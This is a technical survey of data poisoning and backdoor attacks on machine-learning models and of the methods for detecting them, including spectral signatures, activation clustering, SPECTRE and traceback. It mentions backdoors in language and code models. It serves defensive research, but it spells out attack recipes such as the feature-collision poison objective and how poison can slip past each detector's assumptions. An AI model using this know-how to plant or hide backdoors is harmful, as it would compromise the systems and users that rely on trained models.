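# Scanning Training Data for Poison Before Deployment and Tracing It After a Failure

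## Poisoned training data and the two points at which it can be looked for

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. These examples are called the poison, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate.

The attacker needs no access to the model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) that developers often gather training data from crowdsourcing workers, online reviews and the behaviour of their customers. Anyone who can contribute to such a source can poison it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists three documented cases from outside the laboratory: users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, spammers sent millions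 of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed near-identical ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from new data after their release.

A defender can look for poisoned training data at two points. Scanning means searching the training set for suspicious examples, usually before the model is deployed and with no particular failure to explain. Traceback starts after a failure, with an input the model got wrong, and works back to the training examples responsible.

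### Backdoors, clean labels and attacks without a trigger

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose it. Attacks that change the output on only a few inputs are much harder to notice.

The best-known attack of this sort plants a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a network that classifies US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto training images of stop signs and labelled those images as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network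 classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In their scenario the attacker also ran the training, but the backdoor came from the poisoned images. The attack also works on text. Chen and colleagues added a made-up signature to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative, and the resulting classifier labelled positive reviews with that signature as negative.

Both of these attacks use dirty-label poison, meaning that the label is visibly wrong for the content. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on backdoor triggers, notes that a person who inspects the image may see the mismatch. Clean-label poison avoids this problem because the attacker alters the content slightly and the label still looks right. It suits settings where somebody else does the labelling. In malware detection, for example, attackers can submit files to a shared platform, where antivirus software labels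 them. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poison than dirty-label ones.

A triggerless attack targets one chosen input without altering it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, but it can send its own emails to people whose mail is used to train the filter.

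Their method works on the network's representation of an image, the vector of internal activations that the network computes for it, here in the next-to-last layer. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a particular photograph of a fish, *t*, a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, *b*, and searches for an image *x* that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the representation of *x* and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps *x* looking like the dog, so an honest labeller marks it "dog". The first pulls its representation close to that of the fish. When the network learns to call *x* a dog, its decision boundary shifts, and the fish tends to end up on the dog side as well.

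Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison image, and it always succeeded. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the network's parameters. The victim retrained only the final layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so that layer could fit any single image. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

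### Why test accuracy does not reveal the poison

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took pictures of planes, changed one pixel in each, and labelled them "bird". With 500 of these added, the "bird" class holds 5,500 images, 5,000 of birds and 500 of altered planes.

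A network trained on this set classified 92.32% of the 10,000 ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. This 35-image gap is not a warning sign, since some of the other poisoned networks in the same experiments scored slightly above the clean one. But of 1,000 test images of planes with the altered pixel, the poisoned network classified 89.8% as birds, compared with 1.2% for the clean network.

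Validation can miss poisoning because developers measure accuracy on held-out data, which contain no triggers. Gu and colleagues concluded that their poisoned sign reader would have passed validation, since it averaged 89.3% on clean images, against 90.0% for the unpoisoned one. A triggerless attack is even harder to notice because it may change the model's answer on only one input. In the dog-and-fish experiments, average test accuracy fell by 0.2% from 99.5%.

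Poisoning can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged in larger models too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models with four billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks when 0.1% of their pretraining data was poison and 58.3% when none was. The backdoor survived later training on clean data.

The CIFAR-10 case also shows that a poisoning rate means little without knowing what it is a share of. The 500 planted planes are about 1% of the whole training set (500 of 50,500) but about 9% of the "bird" class (500 of 5,500). Methods that examine one class at a time work with the higher share, which makes their task much easier. Papers differ in which share they report. Tran and colleagues describe this set-up as 10% poison, counting the added images against the 5,000 real birds. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues,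 2022) also uses a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, but this is 10% of all training data, or roughly 5,000 images, ten times as many as in Tran and colleagues' set-up.

### From data collection to an observed failure

A defender's options depend on what they have to work with, which grows over time. The table shows this for a developer who trains a model in-house and keeps the training data.

| Point in time | What the defender holds | What is still missing |
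|---|---|---|
| After collection, before training | The examples, their labels, and any provenance records (where each example came from and who handled it) | A model trained on these data |
| After training, before deployment | The above, plus the model and its representation of every training example | Any input known to contain the trigger |
| In service, no failure noticed | The above, plus the inputs that users send | Knowledge of which inputs, if any, are attacks |
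| After an observed failure | The above, plus an input that went wrong and the wrong output | Certainty that poison caused it |

Two of the best-known scanning methods, spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) and activation clustering (Chen and colleagues), can be used before deployment but not before training. Both look for a group of examples whose representations differ from those of the rest of their class, and these representations come from a network already trained on the suspect data. The developer therefore trains once on data that may contain poison, scans the data, removes the suspicious examples, and trains again.

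A scan also covers only the data as they were when it ran. Shan and colleagues point out that an attacker can breach the server after the defence has run but before the model trains. If a method trains twice, the attacker has the same opportunity before the second run.

Traceback belongs in the last row of the table. Its large advantage over scanning is that the defender has the failed input and its wrong output. Someone scanning the CIFAR-10 set has to search ten classes without knowing whether any of them contains poison or what the poison would look like. With a picture of a plane that the model classified as a bird, the defender knows which class to suspect and has a copy of the trigger, even if they haven't noticed the odd pixel. They can also test a suspicion by checking whether the model would still make this mistake without a given group of training examples. There is little time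 pressure, since the analysis does not have to keep pace with live traffic.

Tracing poison after a failure requires that the attack has already worked at least once and that somebody has noticed. The failure may also have nothing to do with poison. The poisoned CIFAR-10 network got about 770 of the 10,000 clean test images wrong, as an ordinary network would, and an attacker can also fool a clean model by carefully altering the input at the time of use. If several attackers have independently poisoned the same dataset, one failed input leads only to the poison behind that failure. Shan and colleagues accept this limit, and their system tries to explain only the observed attack.

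Traceback comes from digital forensics, where investigators work back from the traces of a completed break-in to its origin. Shan and colleagues applied it to data poisoning. They argued that no defence is perfect in practice and that attackers routinely break new defences for neural networks soon after their release, so defenders need an incident response ready for the attacks that get through. They present traceback as a complement to prevention, and NIST likewise describes it as a further layer of defence.

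### Measuring success

Three measures recur in the experiments. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poison. Recall is the share of all poison that the method flags, which some papers call the true positive rate. Attack success rate measures how often the attack works. For a backdoor, it is usually the fraction of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, as *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines it. A triggerless attack has only one target, so researchers repeat the whole attack many times and count how often it succeeds.

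Precision, recall and attack success rate all require information that a real defender does not have. Precision and recall require knowing which examples are poison, and attack success rate requires knowing the trigger or the target. Published figures come from experiments in which the researchers planted the poison themselves.

Low precision is what one should expect when poison is rare, even from a good detector. Suppose a method flags 95% of poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean examples. Run on the whole CIFAR-10 set, it catches 475 of the 500 planted planes and also flags 2,500 innocent images. Precision is 475 out of 2,975, or 16%. With only 100 planted planes it would drop below 4%, though the detector is exactly as good as before. In general, with poisoning rate *p*, recall *r* and a share *f* of clean examples wrongly flagged,

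precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When *p* is small, the falsely flagged clean examples in the second term of the denominator outnumber the flagged poison. To reach 90% precision on the CIFAR-10 set at the same recall, the method could flag only about one clean image in a thousand. Within the "bird" class alone, where poison makes up 9% of the images, the original detector would reach 66% precision (475 of 725 flagged images). That is a good reason to search class by class, but the person scanning does not know in advance which class is poisoned, and every flag in the other nine classes is a false alarm.

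How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged examples. If the developer only deletes them, low precision means losing some clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that a loose removal threshold discards enough clean data to hurt the model, while a strict one leaves enough poison for the attack to keep working. Errors matter more in traceback. Shan and colleagues want to use the flagged examples, together with provenance records, to identify a data vendor or a breached server, so a false positive can mean accusing the wrong party. If several parties supplied the poison together, low recall may also leave some of them unidentified.

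## Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both date from 2018. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) notes that they are still widely used as reference defences. Both methods examine one class at a time and rest on the same idea about what a network learns from poisoned data.

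### Two populations under one label

In the CIFAR-10 example, the label "bird" covers 5,000 birds and 500 planes with an altered pixel. The network learns to label them all "bird", but it identifies the birds by bird features and the planes by plane features together with the trigger. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations.

Tran and colleagues explain that the difference should be large because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label, so training favours a representation that amplifies it. A change to one of an image's 1,024 pixels can therefore shift the whole vector. Chen and colleagues add that the network must still tell ordinary planes from ordinary birds, which keeps the planted planes apart from the birds. Training does not require it to separate different kinds of bird.

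Both methods need a network that has already trained on the suspect data, because the split between poisoned and clean images is not visible in the raw images. When Tran and colleagues applied their method directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Chen and colleagues clustered the raw images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and sorted only 58.6% of them correctly into poison and clean. When they clustered the network's activations instead, they sorted 99.97% correctly.

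### How spectral signatures works

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take one class and compute the representation R(x) of each of its *n* examples, using one of the network's last layers.
3. Subtract the class average R̄ from each representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix *M*.
4. Find the top right singular vector *v* of *M*. This is the direction in which the representations of the class vary most.
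5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poison examples.
7. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

If the birds and the planted planes lie far enough apart, the line between them is the direction of greatest variation, and *v* points roughly along it. Because birds make up ten elevenths of the class, the class average lies *D*/11 from the birds' centre and 10*D*/11 from the planes' centre, where *D* is the distance between the two centres. After squaring, a plane at the centre of its group scores 100 times as high as a bird at the centre of its own.

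Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of each representation and its projection onto a random direction, but neither separated the two groups adequately.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the method is sure to work. Let ε be the share of poison within the class, with ε below one half. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average representations of the clean and poison examples, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

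‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off on the distance from the class average along *v* separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share ε of the clean examples lies beyond the cut-off, and less than a share ε of the poison falls short of it.

The proof rests on how the gap between the groups adds to the variance of the class as a whole. Writing Δ for μ₁ − μ₂, the covariance matrix of the mixed class is

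Σ = (1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms describe the spread within each group and together contribute a variance of at most σ² in any direction. The last term comes from the gap between the averages and contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line connecting them. Under the lemma's condition, this is at least 6(1 − ε)σ², which is more than 3σ². The last term is therefore larger than the other two combined, and *v* must lie within about 35 degrees of that line. Chebyshev's inequality limits how many examples in either group can lie far from their own average, which completes the argument.

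Taking square roots shows that the gap must be at least σ√(6/ε). This is about 8σ when 9% of the class is poison, as in the running example, 11σ at 5%, and 24σ at 1%. A smaller group of poison adds less to the variance of the class, so it must lie further away before *v* points towards it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, including ones with far more points far from the average than real representations may have, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. Their measurements suggest that the method works with a smaller gap. Adding the planted planes to the birds raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding the planes also moved the class average by 6.2. If these figures refer to *M* and to the set with 500 planes, the gap is eleven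 times that shift, or about 68. The birds' standard deviation in their widest direction is 1,194/√5,000, or about 17. The gap is then roughly 4σ, half of what the lemma requires, yet the method found 493 of the 500 planes.

### The original results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested eight pairs of source and target classes, four chosen by hand and four at random. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X or an L, usually in a random colour and position. They added either 250 or 500 poison images to the target class and took representations from the second-to-last block of a residual network, a common type of image classifier. The table gives results for three of the pairs. Its last column shows how often a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake on images with the trigger.

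| Poison | Images added | Attack success before removal | Poison images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as birds | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Planes as birds | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars as cats | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars as cats | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Ships as frogs | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
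| Ships as frogs | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The backdoor disappeared in every case, even where the scan missed a fair amount of poison. In the first row, 57 of the 250 poisoned plane images stayed in the training set, but they were too few to teach the network the trigger again. A scan can succeed without finding all the poison, as long as it leaves less than the attack needs.

The method depends on a gap between clean and poison images that is large compared with the variation among the clean images. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding car images with a trigger. The merged class is more varied than cats or dogs alone, but the method still removed every poison image in all eight runs.

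### How activation clustering works

Chen and colleagues also start by training a network on the suspect data and recording its activations for every training example. They use only the last hidden layer, because adding earlier layers made detection on MNIST worse.

Within each class, Chen and colleagues first compress the activations to ten numbers per example, because distances between points become less informative in very high dimensions. They do this with independent component analysis, which re-expresses the data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. They then run *k*-means with *k* = 2. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

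*K*-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide.

Of the ways to identify a poisoned cluster, comparing cluster sizes takes the least computation. In the activation clustering experiments, over 99% of the poison almost always landed in a different cluster from the clean data, so a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. Clean classes split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker can have poisoned at most, say, 20% of a class can flag any cluster that contains less than 20% of the class.

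Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. It compares each point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster with its average distance to the points in the other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means the boundary between them is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned when its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and then discarding the smaller cluster.

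Exclusionary reclassification takes the most computation of these tests. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the examples left out. If those examples are planted planes, the new network has not learned the trigger and should classify most of them as planes. If they are genuine birds, it should still classify most of them as birds. The test divides the number of examples that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label, and a ratio below 1 marks the cluster as poison. The most common other label also shows which class the attacker took the images from.

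Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on a poisoned and a clean version of each of ten classes. The classes came from MNIST, LISA (a set of traffic sign images cropped from dashboard video) and the film reviews.

| Measure | Ten poisoned classes | The same classes, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
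| Reclassification ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |

Only exclusionary reclassification separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin. The silhouette scores overlap, and the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Cluster size separates poisoned classes from clean ones by one percentage point. The poisoned class closest to the boundary between them was again the warning signs, where 30% of the images were poison.

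Clustering accuracy was above 99.8% for every MNIST digit and 100% on the traffic signs and the film reviews. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6, *k*-means split off the poison instead of separating the digits, with 99.9% accuracy. But the poison made up between about a tenth and a third of the target class in these experiments. With traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor at 10% or less. The results therefore provide little evidence about the low poisoning rates at which the separation lemma requires a very wide gap.

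A person can also check a flagged cluster directly. For images, Chen and colleagues average all the pictures in a cluster. A cluster labelled as speed-limit signs is easy to recognise as poisoned if its average looks like a stop sign with a sticker. For film reviews, they extract each cluster's main topics. In the smaller cluster, which held 479 reviews labelled negative, these included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature.

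### What the thresholds cost

Spectral signatures ranks the examples in a class, but the defender has to supply the number that are poison. The method then deletes 1.5 times that number from every class, whether or not the class is poisoned. In the running example, a defender who correctly assumes 500 poison images deletes 750 from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At least 7,000 of these are clean, so precision cannot exceed 6.7% even if the ranking is perfect.

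The method would also remove 7,500 images from a dataset without any poison. It only cleans a dataset that might be poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) point out in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that it cannot establish whether the dataset is poisoned.

The removal step does little harm to accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the 500-plane case, the network retrained after removal scored 92.68% on ordinary test images, the same as a network trained on the full clean set. In datasets with smaller classes, the same step would remove every example of any class with 750 or fewer.

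If the defender assumes 100 poison images when there are 500, the method deletes 150 images per class and leaves at least 350 planted planes, more than the 250 that gave the attacker 74.2% success in the table above. Guessing too high is safer but deletes clean images unnecessarily. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module, which has open-source code for both methods, sets the assumed poison share to 33% by default and keeps the multiplier of 1.5, so it deletes about half of every class.

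Activation clustering has no fixed quota, so it can leave a clean class untouched. But it needs a rule for flagging clusters, and that rule can fail too. One option in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox treats the smaller cluster as poison. This option would have flagged between 30% and 47% of each clean class in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Tamang used a stricter rule, flagging the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. The tests used CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger, and five training runs at each poisoning rate. When 1% of the training set was poisoned, poison made up 9% of the target class, and clustering flagged 92% of it. At 5%, poison made up a third of the target class, and clustering flagged 96% of it. At 10%, poison made up half of the target class, and clustering flagged nothing in any run, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.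 The smaller cluster was most likely too large for the 35% rule.

Spectral signatures also failed at the same point, with scores that ranked a random poison image above a random clean one only 54.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Tamang found no explanation, but the way the score is calculated may account for it. When half the class is poison, the class average lies midway between the two groups, so squared distances from it are the same on both sides. The lemma does not cover this case because it requires ε to be below one half.

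Clustering also produced false alarms in Tamang's runs on clean data. It flagged no images in three of the five runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000, about 3%, although the runs differed only in their random seed. A defender who saw either of these results would have no obvious way to tell it was a false alarm.

### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures also fails when the gap between clean and poison images does not lie in the direction of greatest variation. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this happens by labelling trucks with one altered pixel as deer and gradually reducing the number of these poison images. The method found 471 of 500, then 103 of 250, then none of 125. With 125 poison images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time before the scan and 83% after the scan had removed only clean deer images and the network was retrained.

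This happens because representations of ordinary deer vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. If the poison differs from them in a direction where they vary little, the difference may be large relative to the usual variation in that direction but still add less variance than the natural variation elsewhere. The top singular vector then picks up the natural variation instead of the poison.

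SPECTRE corrects for this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction. Any extra variance must then come from the poison. Whitening requires the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean examples alone, but the defender does not know which examples are clean.

Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, an algorithm that approximates the average and covariance of the clean majority even when a minority of the data is corrupted. It repeatedly discards points that are too extreme to fit a normal distribution. The whitened representation is

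h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂),

where the hats mark the robust estimates. An ordinary covariance would include the variance that the poison itself adds, and whitening with it would shrink the very direction the defender is looking for. In the test with 125 one-pixel images, SPECTRE found 124 with the robust estimate and 51 with an ordinary one. Without any whitening it found none.

The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had about 5,000 images per class, far too few for 4,096 dimensions, so they first project the data onto its leading *k* singular vectors, where *k* is usually below 100. No single value of *k* worked for every attack, so the algorithm tries a range of values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score after whitening.

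SPECTRE also changes the outlier score, combining directions and giving more weight to those with more excess variance. After whitening, a strong backdoor may stand out in several directions, so a score based on the top direction alone misses part of it. A weak backdoor may stand out in only one direction, and a score based on the vector's total length dilutes that signal. On the one-pixel attack with 500 poison images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while the weighted score left none.

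SPECTRE also reduces the amount of clean data lost. It runs the procedure on every class, identifies the class with the highest average outlier score as the target, and deletes examples only from that class. It picked the right class in every experiment where the attack succeeded more than 33% of the time. In the running example, the defender would delete 750 images instead of 7,500, and precision could reach 67%.

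The table shows how many poison images each method removed when trucks were the source class and deer were the target class. In the three-pixel attack, the attacker alters one of three pixels in each poison image, then alters all three at test time. Using different pixels spreads the poison over several directions. In the wave attack, the trigger is a faint striped pattern across the whole image.

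| Attack | Poison images | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Wave | 500 | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| Wave | 125 | 0 | 16 | 123 |

After SPECTRE cleaned the data, attack success was below 0.5% in all six cases. The activation clustering column comes from a modified version of the method, in which Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster contained more poison and then drew a fixed number of images from it at random. The low figures in that column therefore reflect poor separation by *k*-means, not a badly chosen threshold.

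SPECTRE did less well on other classes. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks with nine other pairs of source and target classes, for a total of 36 runs. In six runs, all of which used three-pixel attacks, the attack still succeeded more than 10% of the time after cleaning. With 125 poisoned images of dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE removed only one of them, and the attack worked 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the network merges the clean and poison representations in an earlier layer, so little difference remains at the layer they examine.

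The defender must still estimate the number of poison images. Overestimating it has little effect on recall, since in three pixel attacks the share of poison removed hardly changed once SPECTRE had deleted as many images as were poisoned. Underestimating it leaves poison behind, as before. The algorithm always names one class as the target, so it would delete images even from a clean dataset, though only from one class.

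### What later work kept

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE were first tested on small classifiers between 2018 and 2021. Later researchers have mostly kept the idea of examining representations class by class and changed the parts that caused problems. Guo and colleagues describe how Xiang and colleagues modified activation clustering by replacing *k*-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits a set of bell-shaped clusters and chooses their number automatically. They made this change because subtle triggers, such as a single pixel, leave clean and poisoned examples too close together for *k*-means to separate.

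*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses SPECTRE's filter in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. It also gives a theoretical reason to keep the robust whitening, by constructing a case in which the poison sits near the centre of the clean data along the direction that the unwhitened method examines. In that case, deleting the highest-scoring examples removes only clean data and so raises the share of poison.

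Recent papers also still use the original spectral score. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes it the same way, from the top singular vector of each class, but flags examples that score well above the class average instead of deleting a fixed number. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code.

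## What a scan has to assume about the poison

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all assume that a network represents poison differently from the clean examples in the same class. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every scan needs some assumption, because nothing in a dataset itself distinguishes a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

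### A trigger is also a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' main example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. By the usual definition this is a backdoor, with the hat as its trigger. Yet every altered training picture is correctly labelled and shows a cat with a hat, which cats do sometimes wear.

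Sometimes the attacker does not have to alter the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball". Deer antlers make a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to label a picture "deer". *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that public image collections already contain many pictures of two objects together, so relabelling some of them can turn an everyday object into a trigger.

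The argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger is a pattern that some inputs contain and others do not. The same is true of a pointed ear, a grassy background or a hat.
2. An attacker can choose a pattern that also occurs in honest data.
3. The poisoned dataset may then be one that an honest collector could have gathered, for instance because many owners photograph their cats in hats.
4. A scan has only the dataset and models trained on it to work with, so it gives the same result whether the hats came from an attacker or from cat owners.
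5. That result is wrong in one of the two cases. To tell them apart, the defender needs something from outside the dataset, such as an assumption about clean data or about attackers.

The tennis ball satisfies the third step completely. The hat pictures satisfy it only roughly, because a person might notice that the hats are pasted in, though Khaddaj and colleagues expect that better photo editing or an image generator would fix this.

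Classical statistical methods for learning from partly corrupted data rely on knowing roughly how the clean data are distributed (for example, in a bell curve), and nobody knows this for photographs.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a defender who must decide whether a dataset contains poison, and who knows the exact distribution of clean data but not what the attacker does. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number of possible examples is finite, the detector needs an enormous dataset. For images of CIFAR-10's size, keeping the error at or below 10% in every case would take at least 10^3697 training images, even if poison and clean examples hardly ever coincide,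 whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The required dataset is a practical size only for very small tables of data.

Both results rule out a scan that works on every dataset against every attack. Scans for a particular kind of backdoor are still possible, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that such scans have succeeded. Evidence from outside the dataset can also help. For example, provenance records might show that a single supplier sent in all the cats in hats.

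### Four assumptions and what they miss

Scanning methods differ in what they assume, and the assumption largely determines which poison they can find.

| Assumption | Poison it can catch | Poison it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Poison and clean examples have separable representations | Triggers that strongly shift the representation | Poison that the network represents like the rest of its class |
| The trigger is small | Patches and single words | Large objects, colour filters and other changes to the whole input |
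| Training on poison does not help with clean data, or the reverse | Dirty-label poison and some clean-label poison | Clean-label poison that also teaches the model something true about its class |
| The backdoor is the strongest feature in the data | Triggers of any form, if each poison example has a large effect | Backdoors weaker than some natural feature, or with so much poison that one more example changes nothing |

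Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can design an attack that violates it.

**Separable representations.** A scan can assume that poisoned examples have representations separable from clean ones without looking for a second group within each class. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) looks for isolated points in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and so has no classes to search. After training the model on the suspect data, the researchers draw random batches of 1,024 images and measure how far each image's representation lies from its nearest neighbours in the batch, such as the 16th nearest. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch with one poisoned image usually contains no other, so all of that image's neighbours are clean images,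 which lie far away.

On a web dataset of about 2.3 million captioned images with 0.01% poison, this distance ranked a random poison image above a random clean one 99.75% of the time. A low poisoning rate helps this method but makes spectral signatures fail. Clean-label poison was harder to find, with figures of 97% on one type of image network and 69% on another, although the attack itself worked only 19% of the time on the second network.

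**Some scans assume that the trigger is small.** They usually examine the trained model first, searching for the smallest change that, when applied to almost any input, makes the model give one particular answer. This is called trigger inversion. The defender can then look for training examples that contain the recovered pattern. A search that considers only small changes would miss a trigger as large as a hat.

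**An effect on model behaviour.** *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) assumes that learning from poison does not improve a model's accuracy on clean data, and that learning from clean data does not improve its accuracy on poison. The method trains a network on a random part of the data, keeps the examples that the network fits best, and repeats this with smaller and smaller selections. If the assumption holds, the final selection should be all clean or all poison. The method sets it aside and starts again on the rest. Finally, it trains one model on each selection, and these models vote on the other selections, with larger selections counting for more. Since most of the data are clean, the models trained on clean data should win the vote.

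This brought attack success below 1% in 134 of 165 tests on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs. But clean-label poison can break the assumption, because a network can still learn about cats from a picture of a cat that has a trigger and the label "cat". Jin and colleagues also exclude natural backdoors by requiring that the trigger have no effect on a model trained only on clean data.

Some defences instead assume that, in the clean data, every feature the model needs appears in more examples than an attacker could poison. They can then guarantee, without finding any poison, that no attack below a certain size will succeed. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic, because many useful features appear in only a few examples. In practice, keeping the model accurate limits the guarantee to small amounts of poison.

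### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the backdoor first. Their method therefore does not try to tell planted features from natural ones.

They define strength by how much one more example changes the trained model. Take a feature that appears in *p* of the *n* training examples. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with this feature when its training data included exactly *k* others that have it. The margin is the model's score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is then

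s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A working backdoor must be strong for at least some values of *k*, because the margin has to rise somewhere between g(0) and g(p). A model trained without the poison does not respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low, and a model trained with all of it does respond, so g(p) is high.

Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more of these images a network was trained on, the larger its margin was on other images with the square, while its margin on clean images did not change.

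A defender cannot calculate the strength of a feature without knowing which examples have it. The method avoids this problem by using datamodels, linear formulas that predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. The datamodel for an example *z* has one weight for every training example, fitted to the results of the many networks trained on random subsets. The predicted margin on *z* is the sum of the weights of the examples in the subset. Each weight therefore estimates one training example's influence, meaning its effect on the model's output for *z*.

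With these weights, the defender can estimate the strength of any feature from the group of examples that have it:

strength ≈ (average weight of the group's members on one another) − (average weight of all other examples on the group's members).

The subtraction is needed because the subsets have a fixed size, so including one more example with the feature means leaving out one without it. A group of examples shares a strong feature if its members support one another's labels much more than the rest of the data does. The defender can look for such a group without knowing what the feature is.

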